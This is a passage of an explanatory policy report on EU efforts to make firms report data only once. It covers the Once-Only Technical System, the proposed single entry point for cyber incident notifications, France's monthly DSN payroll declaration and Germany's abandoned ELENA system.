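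Demand currently looks small. More than half of the countries with a single central contact point for service companies told the European Court of Auditors that it received fewer than 50 requests a year from businesses in other member states. Companies may be avoiding these contact points because they work badly. The auditors found that only six countries let businesses complete all the formalities online.

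### Why the system is late

The Commission adopted the detailed rules in August 2022, 14 months after the regulation's June 2021 deadline, which left governments 16 months to build and connect their systems. In September 2023, three months before the systems were due, the Commission's first implementation report still listed online procedures and OOTS as "forthcoming" (contents page, EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)534*, 2023).

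A bigger obstacle is that OOTS depends on online services that often do not exist yet. It delivers documents into online procedures, so it helps little where a foreign company still has to file on paper or cannot log in. In 2024, only 20.6% of the administrative procedures relevant to the single market were fully online for users from other member states, according to *The 2026 Annual Single Market and Competitiveness Report* (European Commission, 2026).

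Governments are getting better at reusing data they already have. Capgemini's *eGovernment Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), a comparison of online public services, gives pre-filled forms a score of 75.9, up more than 7%. An authority can fill in a form from its own records or those of a neighbouring office without involving any other EU country.

The number of offices involved also slows things down. In Germany and Italy, municipalities and chambers of commerce handle many of the formalities for service companies, so a national ministry cannot finish the work by connecting one database. In early 2026, governments were still asking their authorities which procedures required documents from abroad, according to Interoperable Europe's *Once-Only Technical System, Single Digital Gateway and YourEurope in a nutshell* (2026). The law requires local offices to connect, but those that deal with few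 foreign companies have little reason to hurry.

In February 2026 the Commission and the member states adopted version 2.0 of the technical design, which adds professional qualifications, driving licences and short-term rentals, and handles structured data (data in labelled fields) better. It is not backwards compatible, so governments that connected early have to plan and pay for an upgrade. The Portuguese page describes the remaining challenge as institutional and no longer purely technological. That seems right about the town halls, but losing compatibility two years after launch is also a technical problem.

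### Why OOTS would not replace regular reports

OOTS moves documents that an authority already has. A regular report mostly contains information that no authority has yet, such as last month's wages or last year's emissions, so OOTS cannot fetch that information until the company has reported it once.

The regulation's list of procedures includes submitting a corporate tax declaration and paying social contributions for employees. Governments have to let companies from other member states complete these procedures online. OOTS could supply a supporting document, such as proof of registration, but the company would still have to work out its taxable profit and fill in the declaration.

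The system also does not combine or convert figures. If the Lithuanian document's employee count follows different rules from the Croatian office's, the office still has to ask the firm.

The system also works only between authorities in different countries, so Article 14 does not help a company that sends the same address to two offices in Vilnius. This limit excludes most duplicate reporting, because most companies deal mainly with authorities in their own country. About a quarter of the EU's small and medium-sized firms exported to other EU countries in 2024, according to the European Commission, and exporting goods often requires none of the listed procedures.

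### What "Only Once" would need from it

Von der Leyen's proposal could reuse parts of OOTS, particularly the login, the directories and the secure messages, but the rules for using them would have to change considerably.

| | OOTS now | "Only Once" for regular reports |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities involved | In different countries | Also within one country |
| What starts a transfer | A user's request in a listed procedure | A reporting date or a change in the data |
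| What the authority receives | An existing document | Single data items with agreed definitions |
| Permitted use | One procedure | Every report named in law |
| The company's control | Request and preview before each transfer | Access to the data and a way to correct it |

The change to the trigger is the most legally sensitive. If a company had to request and preview every transfer, a firm with 40 regular reports would have to give 40 approvals instead of filling in 40 forms, which might save time but would not be reporting once. Lawmakers could instead use the existing exception for exchange without a preview and write automatic transfers into tax, labour or environmental law. The company would then be unable to stop an error before it spreads, so it would need a quick way to see and correct what authorities had shared. Wider reuse would also have to respect purpose limitation, the data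 protection rule against using personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one.

Lawmakers would also have to remove the receiving authority's legal duty to ask for the data, which OOTS leaves in place. They would need a binding rule that sets out which reporting requirement ends once the data is available elsewhere, and what happens if the transfer fails on the day the report is due.

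Technically, authorities would have to exchange structured data instead of PDFs. According to EU Monitor, the Commission's single market strategy of May 2025 already aims to move from a "document-based to a data-based Single Market", and version 2.0 of OOTS makes some progress towards this. But OOTS has no procedure for making ministries agree on definitions.

### The Interoperable Europe Act

The Interoperable Europe Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/903, has been in force since April 2024 and deals with an earlier stage, when governments design their systems. Interoperability means that different organisations' systems can exchange data and interpret it in the same way. Since January 2025, public bodies have had to assess the effects on cross-border interoperability before they set binding requirements for cross-border digital public services. With some exceptions, they also have to share their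 software and other solutions with public bodies that ask for them. A board of national and Commission representatives can recommend common solutions, which then carry an official label.

The assessment is probably the part of the act most useful to "Only Once". A ministry planning a new reporting portal might discover, before it buys the software, that its data fields are incompatible with those used elsewhere. But the act does not require the ministry to adopt the definitions used elsewhere, accept another authority's data or drop its own form. It also does not cover duplicate reporting within a single country, unless that country builds common systems for domestic and cross-border use.

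The European Commission expects the act to save up to EUR 5 billion a year. The projected savings from OOTS are similar, and the two estimates may partly overlap because the act and OOTS both depend on authorities exchanging data across borders.

There is little evidence of results so far. In its first annual report, the European Commission acknowledged that it did not yet have comprehensive data. *Pricy black hole or efficiency miracle*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, noted that many of the advances praised in the report were still pilots and that some of its examples, including Estonia's national framework, long predated the act. The European Commission (2025) said in December that work on priority actions would begin once the act's board had adopted its first agenda in 2026. The Commission will generally wait at least two years before measuring outcomes, because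 it expects changes in how administrations work to take that long to appear.

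## One entry point for reporting cyber incidents

In its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a "single-entry point" for reporting cyber incidents. A company would report an incident once, on a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the report would go from there to every authority entitled to it. Industry had asked for this under the slogan "report once, share many", according to the European Commission. The Once-Only Technical System doesn't meet this need because it fetches documents that an authority already holds, whereas after a cyberattack several authorities need a new report from the victim within hours or days.

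The single entry point for reporting cyber incidents is the EU proposal closest to von der Leyen's "Only Once", because it covers whole reports, not just a company's name and address. National governments rejected the EU-level version on 21 October 2026, nine days after her speech in Taormina.

### What a hospital and a bank must report today

Suppose attackers break into a hospital's network, copy 40,000 patient records and encrypt the appointment system. The IT staff discover this at 8 a.m. on a Monday. Two EU laws apply. NIS2, the 2022 directive on network security, covers hospitals, energy companies and other organisations that many people depend on. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anyone who handles personal data.

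By 8 a.m. on Tuesday the hospital must send an early warning to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a public emergency service for cyberattacks, or to another authority its government has chosen. By 8 a.m. on Thursday it must send that office a fuller notice and the data protection authority a separate one. A final report to the same office as the early warning follows within a month. Much of the content is the same across these four submissions to two offices: who was attacked, when, how, and what the hospital has done about it. If the theft puts patients at high risk, the hospital must also tell them, and a website for reporting to authorities would not do that.

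A bank would follow a different timetable. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation for the financial sector, replaces NIS2's reporting duty for banks. Once a bank classifies an incident as major, it has four hours to notify its supervisor. If it discovered the theft at 8 a.m. and classified it as major at 2 p.m., the first notice would be due at 6 p.m. the same day. The GDPR notice would still be due on Thursday.

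Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six laws that the plan would affect. Their current rules differ in almost every respect.

| Law | Who reports, and when | Recipient | Deadline | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Hospitals, energy firms and others, after a significant incident | CSIRT or another national authority | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report a month later | Suspected cause, severity, technical traces of the attack |
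| GDPR | Anyone responsible for personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours | Kinds and numbers of people and records, likely consequences |
| DORA | Banks and other financial firms, after a major incident | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of discovery; update 72 hours later; final report a month after that | Clients affected, duration, countries, losses, root cause |
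| Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive | Designated critical organisations, after a serious disruption of an essential service | National authority for critical entities | 24 hours; detailed report within a month | Users affected, duration, area |
| eIDAS | Providers of electronic signatures and similar services | Supervisory body | 24 hours | The breach and its effect on the service |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices, for exploited flaws and severe incidents | CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report later | The product, the flaw and the fix |

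The last three laws would seldom add to the hospital's work. The CER Directive deals mainly with physical disruption, so it would matter if thieves broke into the server room and the hospital had to close wards. eIDAS would require another notice from a bank that also issues electronic signatures. If the attackers used a flaw in the hospital's software, the software's maker would have to report the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act.

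### How one notice would reach several authorities

Under the Commission's plan, the hospital would log in to ENISA's site, possibly with a business wallet, and send its early warning. ENISA, acting as a technical service provider, would do an initial check of the notice and forward it to the offices named in NIS2, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

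The hospital could later retrieve its report and add to it, as Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting* explains. On Thursday it would enter the technical traces for the CSIRT and the number of patients for the data protection authority, without repeating the rest. Its four submissions to two offices would become three on one site: the warning, a fuller notice for both offices, and the final report. "Report once" therefore means entering each fact once, since the hospital cannot know on Tuesday everything it will learn over the next month.

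Each law already determines which office receives a notice, but somebody would have to decide which answers each office sees. If every office got the full text, the data protection authority would receive details of security holes that it may not need. The hospital might also be less frank with the CSIRT's technicians if an office that can fine it received the same text. The Commission had not settled the matter in February 2026, when it told governments, in slides that form the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that access to personal data would depend on the agreed design.

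The slides also describe a 4 February workshop where ENISA presented possible designs to more than 150 national officials. ENISA could connect existing national reporting sites to the entry point and build the system without storing reports centrally. Authorities could still give each case a number and contact the victim directly. Built-in translation is the only planned function that obviously needs AI.

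ENISA would have 18 months after the law enters into force to build the system, and would have to pilot it for each law it covers. The Commission would then assess whether the system was reliable and confidential. If it was not, companies would have to start using it after 24 months instead of 18.

### The differences between the laws

Alston & Bird point out that the entry point would change how organisations report, but not what they report or when. The hospital would still have to decide whether the attack was "significant" under NIS2 and, separately, whether it put patients at risk under the GDPR, and the answers can differ. A hospital has to tell the data protection authority about a stolen laptop with 200 unencrypted patient files, even though the theft disrupts nothing. An attack that stops a factory's machines may be significant even if it affects no personal data.

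The deadlines also start at different moments. DORA's four hours begin when the bank classifies the incident, while the GDPR's 72 hours begin when the bank becomes aware of the breach. A good website could display both deadlines, but merging them would require a change in the law.

The Digital Omnibus would change the GDPR so that organisations notify the data protection authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, have 96 hours to do so, and use a common template. It would also repeal a separate breach notice for telecoms companies, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*. The higher threshold would probably spare companies more work than the single entry point, because they would no longer have to notify the authority of lower-risk breaches.

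It would help the hospital less, since stolen health records are likely to count as high risk. The hospital's notices to the CSIRT and the data protection authority are now both due on Thursday morning, and the longer deadline would move the second to Friday. The hospital could still send both on Thursday, but separate deadlines are an odd result for a reform meant to align reporting.

DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an association of technology companies, welcomed the entry point in February but said that simplification "cannot stop at the portal". It asked for one template, aligned deadlines and coverage of incidents under the AI Act, which the proposal leaves out, according to Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification*. The entry point would later also take reports required under rules for electricity networks and aviation, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *The EU's new Digital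 Omnibus*.

### Savings and costs

The Commission's best-known estimate, savings of up to EUR 5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, covers all the measures in the package, including those on AI, cookies and data. Its announcement gives no separate figure for incident reporting.

The European Commission supports its case for a single entry point with a survey by the European Cyber Security Organisation, an industry body. 82% of respondents said they have to notify more than one authority after an incident, and 21% said they have to notify five. The 82% figure is consistent with the example, in which the hospital and the bank each report to two offices. But the survey counted authorities and didn't measure hours of work, so it can't be used on its own to estimate a saving.

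By a rough calculation, the saving in working time is small. If 100,000 organisations each reported one incident a year and saved ten hours at EUR 40 an hour, they would save EUR 40 million a year, about 0.1% of the Commission's burden-reduction target. But those ten hours may be worth far more than EUR 400 to a hospital, because the people who write the notices are often the ones trying to restore its systems. The Commission also expects organisations to report more incidents if reporting is easier, which would help the authorities but would not count as a saving.

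In slides circulated by the Council of the EU, the Commission estimates that developing the entry point would cost ENISA EUR 6 million, plus EUR 500,000 for each law added later, and would require eight full-time staff. A national platform for only two or three laws would cost between EUR 150,000 and EUR 1.5 million to set up, or more for complex designs, and would need two to four staff.

If all 27 countries built their own platforms, they would spend roughly EUR 4 million to EUR 40 million in total and need 54 to 108 staff. At the low end of that range, the national platforms would cost about as much to build as the EU one, but running them would take many more people. These figures come from the Commission, which uses them to support its own plan, and countries that already have a platform have spent part of the money.

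### Objections to a central EU site

The European Commission called the entry point "a very clear solution" in its proposal. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden replied in March 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), that it was "unclear and unproven" how the entry point would simplify anything. Their paper mattered because the six countries have over 60% of the EU's population, far more than they need to block a law in the Council.

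Security was their most serious concern. Incident reports describe where hospitals, power companies and ministries are vulnerable, and a site that collected them from 27 countries would be an attractive target. If it failed, organisations across the EU might be unable to report at all.

The Commission had already told governments in February that the design could work without central storage, that security audits and pilots would come before the launch, and that direct channels to national authorities would stay open. Without central storage, attackers would have less to steal, but one who controlled the site could still read reports as they passed through unless the sender encrypted them for the recipient. ENISA could hardly check reports encrypted this way. Companies also want to retrieve earlier reports, so somebody has to store them, presumably the national authorities.

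The six governments also feared that CSIRTs would lose contact with the organisations they help. Under NIS2, a CSIRT should respond to an early warning within 24 hours where possible, and offer guidance if the victim asks. This help may matter more to a small company under attack than the reporting form does. In its February slides, the Commission had assured governments that the entry point "merely provides a tool/conduit" and would not affect these exchanges. That is plausible if the company keeps using a familiar national site connected to ENISA's in the background, but a company that sees only ENISA's form may not know whom to call.

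The governments' third argument was that most organisations work in one or a few countries, so an EU site would complicate reporting for the majority. This is a fair point against a central site, but the hospital sends its two notices to two offices in the same country, so a single national site would help it. At this stage the six governments wanted ENISA to run only an information website that explains where, when and how to report and links to the right national form. The hospital would have found its two forms faster but would still have had to fill in both.

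They did agree with industry on the underlying problem. In their paper, they call for aligned deadlines and templates, harmonised definitions and a common set of data. They treat this work as a precondition for simplification, while the Commission wanted to build the site and align the templates at the same time. Waiting for the definitions makes technical sense, but it also lets governments postpone the single site for as long as they disagree about those definitions.

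### The Council's national entry points

In the first half of 2026, under the Cypriot presidency, the Council moved towards a compromise in which each country would set up a national entry point and ENISA would run only the information site. More than a dozen governments supported this by June, according to Pisonero's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Estonia suggested common open-source software, and the presidency added developing it to ENISA's tasks, which would spare smaller countries some of the cost of building their entry points.

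For the hospital, a national entry point could work as well as the Commission's version if it covered both NIS2 and the GDPR. The June draft did not guarantee this. In *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the presidency of the Council of the EU explains that governments would remain free to configure their entry points, and refers to "at least one" of a list of core tasks. Governments would only have to "endeavour" to make their systems interoperable, and ENISA's recommendations would not bind them. CENTR, the association of Europe's national internet domain registries, opposed a central EU site but also warned that national entry points were still rare and that the plan for them was being weakened.

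Companies that operate in many countries would lose most under the Council's version, because a group with subsidiaries in ten countries might still have to use ten reporting sites. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), an industry appeal from June, asked for one mechanism in place of 27 contact points.

The Council adopted its position on 21 October. The position keeps the national entry points and the EU information point, and adds provisions for more harmonised and cross-border reporting (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, netzpolitik.org, 2026), though not necessarily because they wanted a central EU site. Germany had supported national entry points, and one of its complaints was that the Commission had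 not assessed the impact of the new cookie rules.

### The state of the file in late 2026

The Digital Omnibus consists of two draft regulations, and only the one on AI has become law. It postpones deadlines in the AI Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it has been in force since July. The entry point is in the other regulation, along with much more controversial changes to data protection, cookies and data sharing.

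Parliament has not yet chosen between an EU entry point and national ones. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that includes cybersecurity measures (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). In October, Cornelißen expected Parliament's position in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). That date now looks doubtful because a dispute within the European People's Party, von der Leyen's group, has interrupted the talks, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv.

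The Irish presidency had hoped to reach an agreement with Parliament by the end of 2026, as CENTR's *EU policy update June 2026* (2026) noted. Negotiations cannot start until Parliament has a position. Even if Parliament restored the Commission's version and the law entered into force in October 2027, companies would not have to use the entry point before April 2029, a few months before the deadline for the Commission's burden-reduction target.

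## Payroll data reported once in France and Germany

The EU's plans for company details and cyber incidents do not cover payroll, though employers report on it every month. France and Germany have each tried to collect payroll data once for many uses. France made its system compulsory for private employers in 2017 and still runs it. Germany started its system, ELENA, in January 2010, but the government decided to stop it 18 months later, before any benefits office had retrieved data from it.

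### The French monthly payroll file

The French system is the Déclaration sociale nominative (DSN), a social security declaration that lists employees by name. Once a month, payroll software produces a file for each workplace with every employee's identity, contract, hours, pay and contributions. The employer sends the file to one website, Net-entreprises, which forwards the data to the bodies entitled to it. Farm employers kept the single site they already had. According to Net-entreprises' *La qualité des DSN*, the DSN covers 28 million public and private employees and has replaced 80 procedures.

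Before the DSN, the law that created each form determined its content. Employers entered the same facts several times and had to calculate figures that their payroll did not produce, according to *La déclaration sociale nominative* (2018) by Humbert-Bottin, who at the time headed GIP-MDS, the public body that runs the system. Each year, they sent twelve monthly slips, a yearly summary and a separate yearly declaration just to Urssaf, the network that collects social security contributions. Pension funds, insurers and the unemployment service wanted other forms on other dates.

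The DSN builds on the payroll that employers already run. Employers send the raw data behind each payslip, and the authorities calculate what they need from it. Humbert-Bottin describes this as moving the processing from the company to the authorities. In return, the authorities get a detailed monthly record on every employee.

### From the payslip to the pension fund

A bakery in Lyon pays a shop assistant EUR 2,000 gross for March. Its payroll software calculates her payslip and writes the same amounts into the DSN file, which the bakery submits by 5 or 15 April. A government order specifies which items each organisation receives, so the data can be routed from lists without AI.

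| Recipient | Main use of the assistant's record |
|---|---|
| Urssaf | Collecting social security contributions |
| Basic pension fund | Recording her pension rights |
| Agirc-Arrco, the supplementary pension scheme | Collecting contributions and crediting pension points |
| Health insurance fund | Calculating sick pay and maternity pay |
| Unemployment service | Calculating benefits if she loses her job |
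| Tax administration | Receiving the income tax withheld and pre-filling her tax return |
| Supplementary health insurers | Collecting contributions and ending her cover when she leaves |
| Statistics offices | Employment and wage statistics |

The tax administration also uses the system to send the bakery the assistant's tax rate, because employers have deducted income tax from wages since January 2019. That reform added at most five items per employee to the file. It made 1.6 million companies responsible for collecting the tax, and its success owed much to the DSN, according to *La collecte des prélèvements versés par les entreprises* (2023) by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office.

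If the assistant falls ill in May, the bakery reports only her name and the event. It no longer has to send a statement of her recent wages, because the earlier files contain them. In 2018 the system could rebuild 93% of these wage statements automatically, and sick pay arrived about six days sooner, according to Humbert-Bottin. The same method replaces the certificate an employee needs to claim unemployment benefit, but it worked for only 79% of certificates.

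The system failed for very short contracts. Its designers had assumed that most contracts last longer than a month, so it built the certificate from the previous month's file, which doesn't exist for a contract that starts and ends in the same month. Most contracts that end in France are short, and GIP-MDS was still working on a solution at the end of 2018.

Corrections are also difficult. If the bakery forgets EUR 100 of overtime in March, it can replace the file until the deadline. After that, it has to make the correction in the April payroll and report it in the April file. The software must record that the EUR 100 belongs to March, and each recipient's system must treat it that way. Otherwise the assistant appears to have earned EUR 100 too little in March and EUR 100 too much in April, which matters if a benefit depends on monthly income. In 2018, not all payroll programs could handle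 such corrections.

### Nearly ten years of preparation

France's social protection bodies formed GIP-MDS in 2000 to simplify employers' paperwork. It studied the feasibility of a single declaration in 2006, government inspectors examined the plan in 2011, and Parliament passed the law in March 2012. In the first phase, in 2013 and 2014, the DSN was essentially voluntary and replaced only six reports. Large employers had to use it from May 2015, when it also began to replace the contribution slips. All private employers had to use it from January 2017.

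Officials spent much of the preparation on definitions. They cut 14 definitions of working time to three, adopted a single way of counting staff for the thresholds in social law, and aligned the dates for filing and payment. They also asked the future recipients of the data to justify every item. After long discussions with the offices that had been receiving them, officials removed calculated figures, control totals and items used only for statistics.

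The old yearly declaration had about 800 fields, and the DSN had about 400 when it became compulsory. By 2022 the monthly DSN contained 553 items, though the two DSN counts may not use the same unit. Humbert-Bottin had warned that the DSN could become more complex than the forms it replaced if new uses were added before officials standardised the data.

The whole system relies on one technical standard, NEODeS. It includes a data dictionary, which gives each item one agreed definition and format. It also sets out the checks and the permitted uses. GIP-MDS automatically generates the documentation, the checks and a test tool from this standard, so companies test their files against the same rules that apply when they submit them. Under the old system, the documentation and the checks could contradict each other.

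GIP-MDS had to involve software makers early because their programs would produce the file. It held monthly meetings with them and set up separate groups for accountants, payroll staff and pilot companies. The standard changes every year as laws change, and software makers get three to six months to adapt.

The legal duty mattered because the authorities could not drop the old forms while some employers still needed them. Public employers, for example, were due to join by early 2020, but it took until 2022 for most of them to do so, and nearly 10% still had to use the older channels that year. The state closed those channels to them in 2023. A voluntary system might have satisfied the companies that joined, but the authorities would have had to run two systems indefinitely.

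### Savings that nobody measured

In March 2018 the French budget minister said that the DSN had cut companies' administrative costs by EUR 1.5 billion. This was half the amount forecast in 2014, when the forecast assumed that the DSN would remove 20% of the reporting burden and save about EUR 3 billion a year. The Cour des comptes points out that nobody checked afterwards how much time companies had saved.

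A saving of EUR 1.5 billion a year across 1.6 million companies is about EUR 940 each, or 23 hours of work at EUR 40 an hour. That is plausible for a system that replaced dozens of forms, but the saving would vary greatly between a bakery and a supermarket chain. Surveys by the system's operators found that 73% of companies were satisfied in September 2017, although most had found the start difficult, and that 81% of employers were satisfied in 2020. Employers evidently prefer the DSN to the old forms, but their satisfaction is little evidence of how much they save.

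Some reports remain separate from the DSN. Employers that claim state support for reduced working hours or have subsidised contracts must use another website as well as the DSN. In 2023, employers of freelance performers and stage technicians still had to send monthly certificates to the unemployment service. However, the DSN allowed the labour ministry and the statistical office to shorten two of their surveys.

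### Errors and corrections in the DSN

When a new version of the DSN standard took effect in January 2022, 7% of files, covering about two million employees, did not comply with it. A compliant file can still contain the wrong wage or the wrong contribution rate. One mistake in a payroll program can affect every company that uses it.

The company is legally responsible for such a mistake even if the software maker caused it. By January 2023, 177 of about 250 software makers had signed a charter with GIP-MDS, and their programs produced more than 95% of the declarations. A maker has to pass twelve test cases to sign, but testing again after each yearly update is voluntary. The Cour des comptes recommended compulsory approval of payroll software. A Senate report had proposed something similar in 2022, partly to stop software makers from charging extra for a version that meets the latest standard.

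The more basic problem the auditors found is that Urssaf still collects contributions based on workplace totals, as it did before the DSN, even though it also receives a record for each employee. The bakery's software therefore reports the assistant's wage twice in the same file, once individually and once as part of a total under one or more of 637 contribution codes. The average workplace used 9.3 of these codes in 2021, up from 5.2 in 2008.

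If the two sets of figures differ, an employee may build up benefit rights on pay for which the employer has not paid contributions, or the reverse. The Cour des comptes wants Urssaf to collect from the individual records, but this would first require matching the two sets of categories. Urssaf and Agirc-Arrco may also both contact an employer about the same mistake, with no clear rule on which body's decision is final.

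The DSN also did not simplify the contribution rules, so companies still have to get complicated calculations right before they share the results. In 2021, 28% of the companies that Urssaf inspected got money back because they had overpaid by mistake, compared with 23% in 2014.

France has since put more effort into data quality. Urssaf says it runs automatic checks every month, for instance on the wage ceiling used to calculate pensions. The Cour des comptes had criticised the absence, since 2018, of a body to settle disputes between ministries about the standard. According to the 2025 annual report of GIP-MDS, an interministerial mission now steers the collection and use of social data. A separate committee oversees the simplicity and quality of the declarations (CSQ's *Rapport annuel 2025*, 2026).

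### What Germany's ELENA collected

ELENA is short for the German for "electronic proof of earnings". ITSG, the health insurers' IT company, developed the system. ITSG's *Das ELENA-Verfahren* (2007) traces the idea to August 2002, when the German government decided to give every employee a card with an electronic signature that would let the employment service look up their work and pay.

Germany's roughly three million employers issued about ten million paper certificates a year for employees who were claiming unemployment, housing or parental benefit. An official then re-entered the figures in the benefit office's computer. Under ELENA, employers would send every employee's data to a central database in Würzburg each month, and the benefit office would retrieve it if the employee applied for a benefit.

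Employers had to start reporting in January 2010, two years before the offices were due to begin retrieving data. The monthly record contained the employee's insurance number, income, type of income and contribution group, and the employer's name and address. It also included church tax, because the formula for parental benefit takes it into account. The amount could indicate that an employee belonged to a church that levies the tax.

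The law protected the encrypted database by letting an office retrieve data only with the employee's cooperation. The employee had to use a chip card to provide a qualified electronic signature, which German law accepts in place of a handwritten one. The official needed a card as well. The federal data protection commissioner, Peter Schaar, held the database's master key in trust.

One advantage of ELENA for employees was that they would no longer have to ask their employer for a paper certificate when applying for a benefit, so the employer would not learn of the application.

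### Costs for small firms and benefit offices

In July 2010, as criticism grew, the economics minister asked the National Regulatory Control Council (NKR), an independent body that checks the cost of German laws, to examine ELENA. The NKR's *Auswirkungen des ELENA-Verfahrens auf Wirtschaft, Bürger und Verwaltung* (2010) estimated how annual costs would change once federal start-up funding had ended.

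| Group | Change in annual cost |
|---|---|
| Companies | EUR 90.6 million less |
| Federal employment agency | EUR 41.6 million more |
| Housing benefit offices | EUR 29.7 million more |
| Parental benefit offices | EUR 11.0 million more |
| All together | EUR 8.3 million less |

Companies would have saved three quarters of what the certificates cost them, but the authorities' costs would have risen by almost as much. Electronic signatures were by far the largest item, at EUR 70 million a year. NKR assumed that each signature would cost EUR 25 and be valid for three years, and that the offices would refund applicants. A price EUR 10 higher would have added EUR 25 million a year and turned the small overall saving into a loss.

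Local government disputed even the small saving. According to opposition members of parliament, the municipal associations calculated an extra burden of at least EUR 145 million. The members' questions appear in the federal government's reply, *Einstellung und Kosten des ELENA-Verfahrens* (2011). Germany's 1,374 housing benefit authorities, many of them municipal, would have had to buy equipment and register applicants, and NKR could not estimate their one-off costs.

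The savings for companies were just as uneven. A large company issued about 200 certificates a year and could automate its monthly reports. About nine in ten German firms have fewer than ten employees, and these firms issued an average of one certificate a year but now had to report every month.

Some 270,000 mostly very small firms that entered the data by hand in a free program were the worst affected. Their monthly reports cost EUR 15 million a year, or about EUR 56 per firm, while a typical paper certificate cost EUR 21. The program's developer said it could let these firms report all employees at the push of a button if nothing had changed. NKR estimated that this would have saved EUR 10 million, cutting the cost to about EUR 19 per firm, so a better program might have made ELENA roughly cost-neutral for them.

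Merging reports saved far more than digitising them. An early version of ELENA that covered only unemployment benefit certificates would have cost companies about EUR 1 million a year more than paper. When lawmakers fully integrated ELENA into the existing social insurance reports, the cost fell by EUR 77 million.

ELENA would also have made more work for applicants. In 2010 few people outside professions such as tax advice and law had a qualified signature, so most applicants would first have had to visit a provider and apply for one. The government wanted signatures to become widespread but planned to issue its new identity card without one. People usually claimed housing benefit by post, but under ELENA every earner in the household would normally have had to come to the office in person.

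### The constitutional complaint

On 31 March 2010, 22,005 people filed a complaint against ELENA at the Federal Constitutional Court. Their lawyers, Starostik and Boecker (2010), argued in *Verfassungsbeschwerde ELENA* that ELENA violated people's right to control information about themselves and, because of the church tax data, their religious freedom. They also objected that the law listed only some of the data, while the full description was in an administrative document.

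Employees had a legal right from 2010 to see the records the store held about them, but they could not use it. The operators said they could not provide access before 2012, because even an employee's own request needed the two signature cards. An error in a wage record could therefore have gone unnoticed for two years.

Most of the data would probably never have been used. The store had received about 700 million records by August 2011, or roughly 440 million a year, and NKR expected 8.45 million retrievals a year. Even if each retrieval used twelve records that no other retrieval used, the offices would have used less than a quarter of the records. NKR also warned that continuing to collect data while retrievals were suspended might be unconstitutional, because it would no longer be proportionate.

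The government then planned to postpone retrieval to 2014, while employers continued reporting to keep the test running. The civil liberties group Humanistische Union pointed out that the database stored records for two years, so everything employers sent before 2012 would have been deleted before an office could use it.

### The end of ELENA and its successors

The economics and labour ministries announced on 18 July 2011 that they would end ELENA as soon as possible. They said the electronic signatures required by data protection law were spreading too slowly, and most people would not have one in the foreseeable future. That was a real obstacle, but the official explanation leaves out that the signatures were only necessary because ELENA was designed to store sensitive data on nearly everyone with a job.

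ELENA's total cost is unknown. The government told parliament that it had no figures for companies, states and municipalities. The law provided up to EUR 11 million a year in federal money for the central systems, and the employers' confederation estimated that companies had spent several hundred million euros. According to Kommune21, industry complained that the state had again started a technology project at great expense and then suddenly stopped it, while data protection officials welcomed the cancellation.

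The repeal took effect on 3 December 2011 and ended the employers' duty to report. The data protection commissioner announced on 16 April 2012 that all the data had been deleted.

*ELENA-Nachfolgeprojekte Bea und OMS*, a parliamentary question by Korte, Birkwald and colleagues (2012), describes two projects that followed ELENA. OMS was a two-year study of how to improve the electronic reports that employers already sent to the social insurance bodies. Bea, planned for 2014, would let employers send the employment agency an electronic certificate when an employee left. Bea would be optional, and employers would not need a signature.

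Bea needs no central store because single reporting is no longer the aim. It reduces paper and retyping at the employment agency, but the employer still fills in a certificate for a known purpose, even if other authorities already have some of the same wage data.

### Sending data on or storing it in advance

The DSN and ELENA collected similar data every month. Urssaf needs the Lyon bakery's file as soon as it arrives, to collect contributions. If the bakery's assistant later loses her job, the unemployment service can reuse data that the bakery had to report anyway. A bakery in Leipzig would have sent similar data to ELENA every month in case its assistant ever claimed one of three benefits.

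This difference also explains why small firms fared better in France. The DSN replaced regular reports, whereas ELENA replaced an occasional certificate with a monthly report and left the other social insurance reports in place. Small French firms can also leave the work to an accountant. By August 2023, accountants were preparing the files of 52% of the companies in the system, according to GIP-MDS's *Déclaration sociale nominative* (2023). These firms pay for the service, but most would probably need someone to run their payroll anyway.

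In France, the bodies that received the data pooled staff and money in GIP-MDS and adapted their systems, and they got better data in return. Under Germany's ELENA, municipal offices would have had to pay for cards, registration and a EUR 1.30 fee per retrieval so that mainly larger companies could save money. The offices would have saved EUR 17.1 million a year but taken on EUR 99.4 million in new costs, so they had little reason to defend the project when it ran into trouble.

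ELENA also postponed the work on definitions that France did first. German benefit laws defined income in many different ways, so the monthly record had to contain enough detail for all of them. NKR and the data protection commissioner both called for fewer definitions, which would have made the record smaller and less intrusive.

France has since moved some way towards Germany's idea. A database of monthly income has combined DSN data with data on pensions and benefits since 2020, so that authorities can use it to calculate payments. In 2023 the government planned to use the database from late 2024 to pre-fill claims for the minimum income benefit and a top-up for low earners. Unlike ELENA, it adds little work for employers, because it mostly reuses wage data they already send for other purposes.

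It did require one more definition, because none of the amounts on a French payslip, whether gross, taxable or paid out, matched the income that counts for these two benefits. From July 2023, payslips therefore had to include a "net social" amount, which employers also report in the DSN. If the bakery's software gets this line wrong, the assistant may receive the wrong amount, so the Cour des comptes insists that claimants still be able to correct the pre-filled figure.

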